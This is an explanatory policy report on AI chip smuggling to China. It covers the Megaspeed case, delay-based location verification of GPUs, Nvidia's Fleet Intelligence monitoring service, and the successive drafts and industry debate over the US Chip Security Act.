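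Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, a senior Megaspeed executive, from late 2024 until early 2026, and the Commerce Department was investigating her company throughout. He did not tell Nvidia's board or the government about the relationship. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. He denies giving her sensitive information. He testified that she phoned him after the authorities in Singapore detained her, that he then spoke to Teter, and that he believed Teter had contacted the Commerce Department to find out more (ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe’*). Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department's inquiry, but no public evidence yet shows that it did.

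Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later, on the day BIS blacklisted Megaspeed. Nvidia said senior officials in the US administration, which regulates its exports, had assured it that his return posed no national security risk, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. Federal investigations into Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, were still open at the time.

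### Paying informers, and the size of BIS

Both cases depended on facts that insiders knew and inspectors did not. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have BIS pay people who report export violations. CNAS recommended such a scheme, modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011. From those figures, CNAS estimated that the tips had brought in between $7 billion and $22 billion.

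Rewards for reporting chip smuggling could be very large, because BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of a transaction. If BIS proved a $100 million diversion and collected the maximum fine of $200 million, the informer would get between $20 million and $60 million at the same 10 to 30 percent. A reward of that size might persuade a warehouse worker or shipping clerk to report a diversion.

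The scheme depends on BIS collecting the fine. A foreign shell company can close and leave no assets, so rewards would work best when the violator is a solvent company, such as an American server maker. The bill is not among the three chip measures that Eastland reported in the annual defence bill.

BIS would also need people to follow up on the tips. CNAS put the bureau's total budget in mid-2025 at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. It estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. The White House asked for $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of 64 per cent. BIS had especially few staff abroad, and in 2023 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

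BIS knew enough to investigate Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Before that, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, and Reuters had reported in June that Washington was holding off on listing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Adding a name to the list takes few resources, so these delays look more like policy than a lack of money or staff. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts has demanded an explanation from the Commerce Department. During Huang's hearing, the press reported that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have intervened to hinder smuggling investigations, though nobody has established that he did. He is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors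 on 17 December.

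## How a chip's location is checked, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Inspectors in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases looked at servers in person, so they saw only what the owner let them see. Someone in another country can also estimate where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, as long as the chip is running and online. Nvidia offers a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where chips are. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the service.

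### Why satellite positioning does not work

A GPS receiver works out its position from satellite signals and reports it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that these signals are too weak to get through data centre walls. Metal racks and radio interference make reception worse inside. An AI chip would also need an antenna, and its designers have little room for one.

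Civilian GPS signals are easy to fake because they carry no encryption, and chip smugglers have a reason to fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong.

### Timing the reply

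IAPS recommended delay-based location verification, which uses trusted servers at known places, called landmarks. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that chip.
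4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature is a form of attestation. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that without a signature, an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy to answer. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go there and back, so the greatest distance is

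$$d_{\max} = \frac{t}{2} \times 200 \text{ km}$$

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, but nothing beats light in a vacuum, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Using that speed gives a strict limit of 1,500 kilometres for the same reply.

Both figures are upper limits. The chip takes a little time to sign, and cables rarely run in a straight line, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit.

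### A chip licensed for Malaysia

Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data centre in Malaysia and suspects that it is in southern China. A landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends it a challenge. The distances below are approximate and follow the earth's surface:

| Where the chip is | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Fastest possible reply through fibre | Fastest possible reply at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
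| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 290 km | 2.9 ms | 1.9 ms |
| Sanya, on Hainan island, China | 1,880 km | 18.8 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Guangzhou, China | 2,550 km | 25.5 ms | 17 ms |

If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server, or within 750 if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. It could be in Malaysia, Singapore, Sumatra or southern Thailand, but not in China, so BIS could close the case.

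If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is somewhere within 4,000 kilometres. That area includes Guangzhou, but also all of Malaysia and most of India, so the chip might be in Malaysia on a slow connection. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a paper on identifying rented chips, explains that whoever controls the machine can delay a reply but can't make it arrive faster than physics allows. A quick reply therefore shows that a chip is near, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly.

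Using more landmarks narrows the area. Suppose the same chip answers a server in Hanoi in 11 milliseconds and one in Taipei in 12. If the signals travel at fibre speed, the chip must be within 1,100 kilometres of Hanoi and 1,200 kilometres of Taipei. The only inhabited land inside both circles is in southern China, including Hong Kong and Macau. If the signals travel at light speed, the circles grow to 1,650 and 1,800 kilometres, and the overlap also includes northern Vietnam and much of Taiwan. Even then, the chip has certainly left Malaysia, the country it was licensed for, because every part of Malaysia is more than 1,650 kilometres from Hanoi.

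*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how programs can combine estimates from many servers to search for a chip's most likely position. A simpler rule would probably be enough for export controls. IAPS proposed setting a time limit for each place and treating any chip that misses it as possibly being somewhere forbidden. The owner would then have to show that the chip is where it should be, and BIS wouldn't have to find it.

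### How slow networks affect the result

IAPS tested the rule on real internet delays, using a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo, about 400 kilometres away, took 4.665 milliseconds one way, which gives a limit of 933 kilometres. That was low enough to rule out China. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, more than three times the true distance. A chip resold from Tokyo to Shanghai would fail the check, but so might a chip still in Japan with an equally slow connection.

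Some routes are very indirect. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is.

If the check assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, faster cables can't make a distant chip look near, but many chips that are where their owners say they are would answer too slowly to prove it. IAPS thought this might happen in more than half of cases. Assuming the slower speed of light in fibre lets more of these chips pass, but leaves a margin that a well-equipped smuggler might exploit. More landmarks near the permitted data centres would help under either assumption.

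### Accuracy

Published figures for accuracy vary widely, mostly because they are based on different numbers of landmarks. IAPS gave a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. The paper on rented chips measured a limit of 79 kilometres for a B200 near a dense group of servers and 298 kilometres for an older V100 with fewer servers nearby. Among groups that campaign for location checks, the CAIS Action Fund gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 kilometres), and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (97 kilometres) and claims near-perfect accuracy at country level.

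The most cautious figure, a best accuracy of about 20 miles (32 kilometres), comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports it from another outlet's account of CSET's work. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduced CSET's report on tracking AI chips in October.

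Even the larger errors are much smaller than the 2,550 kilometres between Kuala Lumpur and Guangzhou, so the method is suited to checking whether a chip is in Malaysia or China. It is much less useful near a border, because data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor can be less than 20 miles from data centres in Singapore. A licence may also name one site and one operator, and a company could move chips between two buildings in Johor without the check detecting it.

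### The H100 trial, and the cost

People already use versions of this method. Google tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* in May 2025. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies time signals to check that data is stored in the country where the law requires it.

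Researchers have also tried the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported that their demonstration used the chip's existing ability to prove its identity and ran the landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the demonstration as rudimentary. It shows that the parts work together on a chip Nvidia was already selling in 2022, but a trial on that scale can't show how many false alarms the method would produce across hundreds of thousands of chips in dozens of countries.

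IAPS's cost estimates have risen. In 2024 it thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough to catch smuggling and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. By 2025 its estimate was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to

$$100 \times \$25{,}000 = \$2.5 \text{ million} \quad\text{to}\quad 500 \times \$25{,}000 = \$12.5 \text{ million}$$

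a year, plus less than $1 million for a firmware update, a change to the software built into the chip. If the network served only 100,000 chips, the higher figure would be $125 per chip each year, less than half a per cent of the reported price of an H200. The estimate leaves out the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, which would need trained staff at BIS or at the companies.

James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer who now works on compute security at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, doubted that the update would be "that much work" for Nvidia, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The article also reports that Nvidia has acknowledged that a system for sending limited data, including location, would be technically feasible.

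Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster sponsors a bill that would require location checks, so his recollection is weaker evidence than Nvidia's own acknowledgement or the H100 trial.

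### What timing can't show

A chip can respond only when it is running and online, so the method reveals little during shipping and storage, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. This gap is serious because smugglers often move servers on before anyone installs them. A server that went from a Malaysian warehouse to China would never have responded from Malaysia, so the only warning sign would be the missing response. Honest customers can also be slow to unpack their servers, so BIS would need a deadline for chips to come online and a list of the chips it expected to respond.

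The checks are also vulnerable to tampering. Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, and Tee and Happel warn that one might extract the secret key. An attacker might also interfere with the network or break into a landmark. IAPS concluded that the checks would probably deter companies that fear getting caught but could not always stop a government willing to spend heavily. Smugglers who run shell companies fall between the two, and the extra cost and risk may matter to them.

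Tee and Happel proposed identifying a chip by a fingerprint of tiny manufacturing differences instead of by the key. They ran a program on 24 rented H200s, ten times for each of two settings, and recorded the order in which parts of each chip finished a task. They matched a fingerprint to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time from the better of two runs. However, they had only 24 chips to tell apart and did not test whether fingerprints stay the same after a chip is moved or its temperature changes.

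Each run also took about 2.9 seconds. If the time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance estimate would be off by 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Guangzhou. The program would need far steadier timing before it could replace the key in a location check.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key in future chips. It also suggests having the chip time the signals itself and report only that it is inside a permitted area, which would reveal less to the regulator.

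Finally, checking who is using a chip, or what it is computing, requires methods other than location checks. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Johor over the internet while the chip stays where its licence requires it to be.

### Inspections and physical trackers

On-site inspections can catch some things that timing checks miss. An inspector can open a box that has never been online, count the chips, and check which data centre they are in. But visits are expensive, BIS has few staff abroad, and an owner can set out replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check that the machines work. They suggest that the strongest confirmation that a chip is genuine is to have it sign a challenge while it is running.

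An inspection is also limited by the access the owner allows. In autumn 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is consistent with his later testimony about unopened boxes only if he was counting installed chips, in which case the count could not show whether any were missing.

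Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of a large shipment is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance of discovering at least one gap is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If a third of the chips were missing, ten random requests would reveal that some were gone 98 per cent of the time. If a tenth were missing, it would take about thirty requests to reach 96 per cent. The inspector has to choose the chips from a list of serial numbers, because an owner would choose ones that were still there.

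Avellar and Grunewald suggest doing this kind of sampling without a visit. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. It would be hard to get a chip from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in time. The burden on owners would be small, as data centres already swap out faulty chips. One study of 1,056 GPUs found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. However, BIS would need a registry of every chip and its owner, as well as embassy staff who could recognise a fake, and it has neither.

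Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but an owner could stage the scene or, increasingly, generate it with AI.

Physical trackers work best during shipping, when timing checks can't help. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers. A tracker can expose a smuggling route even if nobody plugs the server in. It stops being useful once someone finds it or its battery runs out, so it suits an investigation of one suspect shipment better than years of monitoring. Short-range radio tags can be read from about 100 metres away at most, so every data centre would need its own readers.

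Avellar and Grunewald propose combining methods, with timing as the routine check and visits reserved for risky sales or odd results. That makes sense given how few people BIS has. It would have helped most with chips that a buyer installed in Malaysia and moved later. For servers diverted in transit, a tracker or an informer would probably still be better.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced optional monitoring software for data-centre operators. Nvidia said customers would install it themselves to track their GPUs' power use, temperature, errors and how busy they were. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, reported that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in by measuring delays in communication with Nvidia's servers.

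In response to the charge that location checks amount to a backdoor, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence contained no hardware tracking technology and could not change or switch off a GPU, according to Converge Digest. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an optional tool would do little against smuggling because smugglers could choose not to install it.

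The service became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. According to Nvidia's announcement, the customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent collects data about the server, its GPUs and the links between them, and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it sends.

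The service also runs attestation once a day or on request. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a certificate stored on the chip. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but does not by itself show where the GPU is.

Nvidia's announcement covers location only briefly. Customers can group machines by physical or cloud site and see them on a worldwide display. The announcement does not explain how the service confirms that a machine is at a given site, and it doesn't mention export controls.

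The agent runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the last two. Fleet Intelligence therefore offers its weakest assurance on Hopper chips such as the H100, which make up much of the older smuggled supply. This is probably because Nvidia chose not to support attestation on Hopper, since the researchers' trial used an H100's own ability to prove its identity.

### From optional to required

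According to Bloomberg, Nvidia began in November 2026 to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

Nvidia went further on 30 November, a day before Huang's closed-door interview with House members, and said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all neoclouds based outside the United States. Its stated aim was to help combat "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia now said customers could use the service to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. It also said it would keep checking products at customers'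 sites.

In its announcement, Nvidia did not give a start date, list the chips covered, or say whether BIS would see the data outside an audit, according to Voltgrid News. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* added that Nvidia had disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not explained how an audit would establish a chip's location. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company that didn't comply, which is a strong threat while demand exceeds supply, but it would have less effect on a shell company that planned to buy once and disappear.

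The requirement also depends on Nvidia knowing which chips should appear in the system. A smuggler in China has no reason to install the agent, so Nvidia would have to look for chips it sold that never appeared. Missing chips are hard to spot when they were sold through server makers and resellers. The requirement doesn't cover buyers that don't call themselves neoclouds.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but no outsider has checked this figure. Megaspeed alone imported a similar number.

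Some sellers in the region are willing to use the tool. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, told CRN that his firm would adopt it if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs. He was more worried that BIS's new licence requirements could end up "vilifying an entire region".

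## The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some kind of check on advanced AI chips sent abroad, whichever company designed them. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version a week later with four Democrats and three Republicans. Trade associations opposed it from that summer on, Nvidia avoided endorsing it, and the sponsors rewrote it several times. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said foreign neoclouds would have to run Fleet Intelligence. Three days later Tim Scott agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill.

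### How the text changed

Cotton's original text is the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a much-revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. In June, Huizenga offered a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), for the House defence bill. Negotiators had not released the final text when Eastland described it on 4 December.

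| Version | What companies must do | Deadline | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, May 2025 | Fit each covered chip with location verification before export; report credible signs of diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | Nobody |
| House committee, March 2026 | Secure each chip by inspections, a company's signed confirmation, timing checks or another method that can reveal illegal diversion; report when the method fails to confirm this | One year | Commerce, after consulting other departments |
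| Offered for the House defence bill, June 2026 | Choose from the same methods, in line with a study that Commerce must finish first; report failures if Commerce decides to ask for this | One year, with the study due in 210 days and a draft rule in 270 | Commerce, after consulting three departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice |
| Final defence bill, as of 4 December 2026 | Use location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion to countries such as China | Not reported | Not reported |

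Most of the concessions date from the bill's first summer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, extended the deadline from 180 days to a year and limited the bill to chips marketed for AI data centres, which excluded gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. It exempted companies that only manufacture other firms' designs, as TSMC does. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which had a large effect because an inspector's visit can secure a chip without any change to the chip itself.

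If a company shipped 1,000 B200s to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, Cotton's text would require the chips to have a working location check before they left. A licensed seller who learned that some had moved to a site not named in the licence application would have to tell BIS. Under the June 2026 text, an American cloud company running the data centre could confirm from time to time that all 1,000 were there and under its control, without any chip having to respond to a signal. (The bill calls this an attestation, meaning a signed statement rather than cryptographic attestation.) A Malaysian company running the data centre might have to accept audits.

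The later versions also require the check to show only whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or one that Commerce adds. Moving a chip to Thailand without permission would break the rules, but the check would not have to detect it. This narrower requirement suits timing checks, which are far better at telling countries apart than at telling buildings apart.

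Some supporters of location checks think the sponsors gave away too much. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objected that the committee required "periodic" audits instead of random ones. That is a serious gap, given that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly prepared replicas for an inspection they knew about. Rehman also calculated that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, with two years for the assessment and two more to act on it. Cotton's text set a limit of three years and obliged Commerce to require any mechanism it judged appropriate, while the current text only allows Commerce to do so.

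Huizenga's June amendment loosened the committee's version further. The committee had told Commerce to require reports whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden countries, and the amendment made those reports optional. The committee's version called for checks "to the maximum extent practicable", but the amendment calls for them only to the extent that they match Commerce's own recommendations. A Commerce secretary who disliked the idea could therefore recommend very little and require no more than that.

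The waiver is harder to abuse, at least as written. Commerce would have to find that the checks unduly burden American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that its existing export powers have failed to deal with a large supply of foreign chips without such checks. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis, but Congress could stop the waiver only by passing another law. The provision addresses the industry's fear that only American firms would bear the burden while Huawei sold unmonitored chips.

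### Unproven and too costly

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet (a technology lobbying group) and other trade bodies wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reported that they asked it to reconsider "burdensome" tracking requirements that could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", and to fully review technical feasibility before legislating. They also pointed out that many data centres are air-gapped (cut off from outside networks), so a chip there could not answer a signal. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill again and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

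The first letter's point about the 180-day deadline was fair. Major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, so a hardware mechanism could not have met the deadline. A software one might have. IAPS, the think tank that proposed timing checks, estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that, according to the team behind the H100 trial, a few "generalist software engineers" had built its prototype within weeks. But that prototype ran on borrowed servers and was far from a service that BIS could rely on to accuse a company of smuggling. Even a six-month rollout would take about the full 180 days, leaving no time to fix mistakes.

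The associations' demand for proof at scale is weaker. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, noted that they wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress required it, but that few companies would deploy it without a requirement. Phasing in the requirement, starting with a few high-risk countries, would solve this problem. The June amendment allows this because it lets Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and company.

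By March 2026 the infeasibility claim also applied to only part of the bill, because the committee's version accepted audits and signed confirmations, which need no new technology and work in an air-gapped building. ZDNet Korea (2026), relaying Bloomberg, described this version as light regulation that recognised companies' existing security practices. Commenting on the vote, Nvidia said it was working closely with customers and the government on compliance as export controls expanded.

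The only official cost figures come from the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The office expected BIS to need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year, or $12 million up to 2031. It also found that the bill's mandates would cost private companies less than $214 million a year. That finding leaves out what Nvidia or AMD would spend on the checks, because the office did not count conditions for getting an export licence as mandates, since nobody is entitled to a licence. It covers only companies that need no licence and would have to hand over information they already have. The timing network that IAPS costed would be a trivial expense for Nvidia, but regular audits of hundreds of foreign data centres would probably cost far more.

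The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, objected on different grounds. It argued that security mechanisms would need extra components and power and would slow chips down, and that even a slight loss of performance matters across a large cluster. This could be true of new hardware, but the June amendment bars Commerce from interpreting the act as telling it to require location checks that need physical changes. A chip that occasionally signs a random number loses almost no working time.

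The Center also wrote that an accurate location may not mean much. A chip in Singapore could belong to a Microsoft data centre or to a Chinese shell company training a model. That is right, and it is a reason to check customers as well as locations, but it doesn't justify letting chips go to China unnoticed.

### Beijing's summons and Nvidia's post

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and that American experts, whom it did not name, had described the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features.

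David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, replied on 5 August with a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no such features and should not have them. He argued mainly that a built-in control that someone other than the owner can operate gives hackers and hostile governments a single weak point to attack, and that nobody can guarantee only the intended party will use it. He distinguished such controls from the tools that let a phone's owner locate or wipe it remotely, writing that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

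The post addressed Beijing on what the H20 contained and Washington on what future chips should contain. Its objection to kill switches had more basis in the bill than the bill's supporters admit. Cotton's text had no clause about kill switches, but it told the departments of Commerce and Defense to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a description that covers slowing or disabling them. If Commerce then judged such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on every exported chip within two years, without another vote in Congress.

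The July 2025 draft had already dropped that study, along with one on workload verification (checking what a chip is computing). The drafters added a clause disclaiming any mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment has the same clause. As an argument against that version, Reber's post mostly attacks things the sponsors don't propose.

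Under Reber's distinction between backdoors and user-controlled software, a timing check that the owner installs and can inspect is not a backdoor. But the owner doesn't fully control a mandatory check, because switching it off would break the rules. The CAIS Action Fund quoted Reber's sentence in defence of the bill without addressing this limit on the owner's control. Under the committee's version and the June amendment, though, Commerce could offer an owner who switched off the check an audit instead.

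The Action Fund also overstated the disclaimer when it wrote that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Under the June wording, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders the chip or "meaningfully" undermines its cybersecurity. Commerce therefore has no duty under the section to require such mechanisms, but the clause does not ban it from doing so. The words "backdoor" and "spyware" do not appear in the clause, and "meaningfully" was not in the July 2025 draft. Another clause in the same list preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers, and BIS already has wide discretion over the conditions it attaches to licences. The act would not stop a future government from demanding kill switches, though that government could probably try without the act too.

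### The Clipper chip, and how a mandate can grow

The precedent critics cite most is the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls. With each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which let officials with the right keys decrypt the call. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that an AT&T researcher revealed a major flaw in 1994 and that only one commercial phone ever used the chip. It fears that a security mechanism on AI chips would also give attackers a way in, and that hospitals and military systems would have the same flaw, since American and allied customers buy the same chips.

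The CAIS Action Fund answered that a location check needs no new hardware, cannot read any data and works in the open, whereas the government kept Clipper's algorithm secret. These differences are real, since the Clipper chip was designed to let a third party read private calls, while a timing check shows an outsider only how far away a chip might be.

The 1994 flaw is also a poor example of what the critics fear, because it did not make ordinary users' calls easier to intercept. The researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that a user could forge the access field so that the phone would still encrypt the call but officials could not decrypt it. The flaw is a better precedent for the industry's other complaint, that determined smugglers will fake the checks.

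One version of the security objection still holds. Any program that handles a chip's secret key and answers outside messages gives attackers one more thing to probe, even if its purpose is harmless. The requirements can also grow, because the June amendment requires Commerce to review possible improvements within two years, and then annually for three more, and allows it to make them compulsory. Commerce must examine any method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised "use, access, or exploitation", which is much broader than finding out whether a chip is in China.

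In January 2024, researchers at RAND and the Center for a New American Security separately proposed controls built into chips. One of RAND's proposals would make a chip stop after a set amount of processing until its user renewed a licence, and another would limit which other chips it could work with. No current version of the act requires anything like this, but it isn't irrational for a company to oppose location verification because such controls could be added later.

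### Foreign buyers

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a Townhall opinion piece by a former congressman, predicts that customers will avoid American chips if Congress adds licensing and tracking requirements, as they did American satellites. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, and American makers lost business. The Information Technology Industry Council has also warned that tracking could make American chip companies less competitive.

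The satellite controls were well meant and backfired, but buyers could leave American suppliers only because other countries could build satellites without American parts. The congressman's evidence that chip buyers could also leave is the growth in Huawei's shipments inside China. Both governments were restricting Nvidia there, so that growth doesn't show what a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would do. As long as Chinese companies themselves are paying several times the normal price for Nvidia servers, a foreign customer who dislikes location checks has few alternatives.

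Distrust could still reduce sales later, even if it is unfounded. A bill in Congress was enough for the Cyberspace Administration to make a public accusation, without a law or an actual backdoor, weeks before Chinese officials told companies to cancel Nvidia orders. Beijing had other reasons to want the orders cancelled, including protecting Huawei, so nobody can say how much the tracking proposals mattered. A government choosing a supplier for the next decade can read Nvidia's published code, but it can't know what Commerce will require in 2029. The June amendment makes some allowance for such buyers by telling Commerce to work out how the rules apply in countries with strict data laws.

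Supporters reply that checks would help exports. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without verification, the government must choose between blocking sales to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. BIS gave some support to this view in November 2026, when it imposed new licence requirements on Malaysia, Singapore and four other countries. But the bill doesn't guarantee chipmakers easier exports in return for tracking. The 2025 and 2026 versions require Commerce only to consider recommending looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. The July 2025 draft suggested faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms, while the June 2026 amendment mentions only unspecified "incentives".

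### The supporters

Groups that agree on little else support the bill. They include the CAIS Action Fund, which worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that wants American technology to spread quickly. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote. Dorsey (2026) argued for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Shipment-tracking companies, which could gain business from a requirement to monitor inventory, sent a letter of support in June 2026. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also recommended exploring location verification.

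Supporters argue that location checks can be a deterrent even if they are imperfect. Faking one chip's location may be easy, but a large data centre would have to fake thousands, which the Foundation for American Innovation thinks would put off the biggest buyers. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House committee, spoke of confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

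Some of the supporters' claims go too far. The Foundation for American Innovation suggested that a firmware update could locate chips that Nvidia exported years ago, but whoever holds a smuggled chip would have to install it. The CAIS Action Fund wrote that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. But both Cotton's text and the June amendment let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and demand the information it needs for that. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty. Supporters who want the record can't also reassure customers that the government will see almost nothing.

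### After Fleet Intelligence

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking untested and potentially infeasible. Nvidia, its largest member, had already introduced software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Dorsey pointed out in May that only a requirement to use the software was missing. In November, Nvidia itself required foreign neoclouds to use it, and after Huang's Senate hearing the company promoted it as a "new piece of technology".

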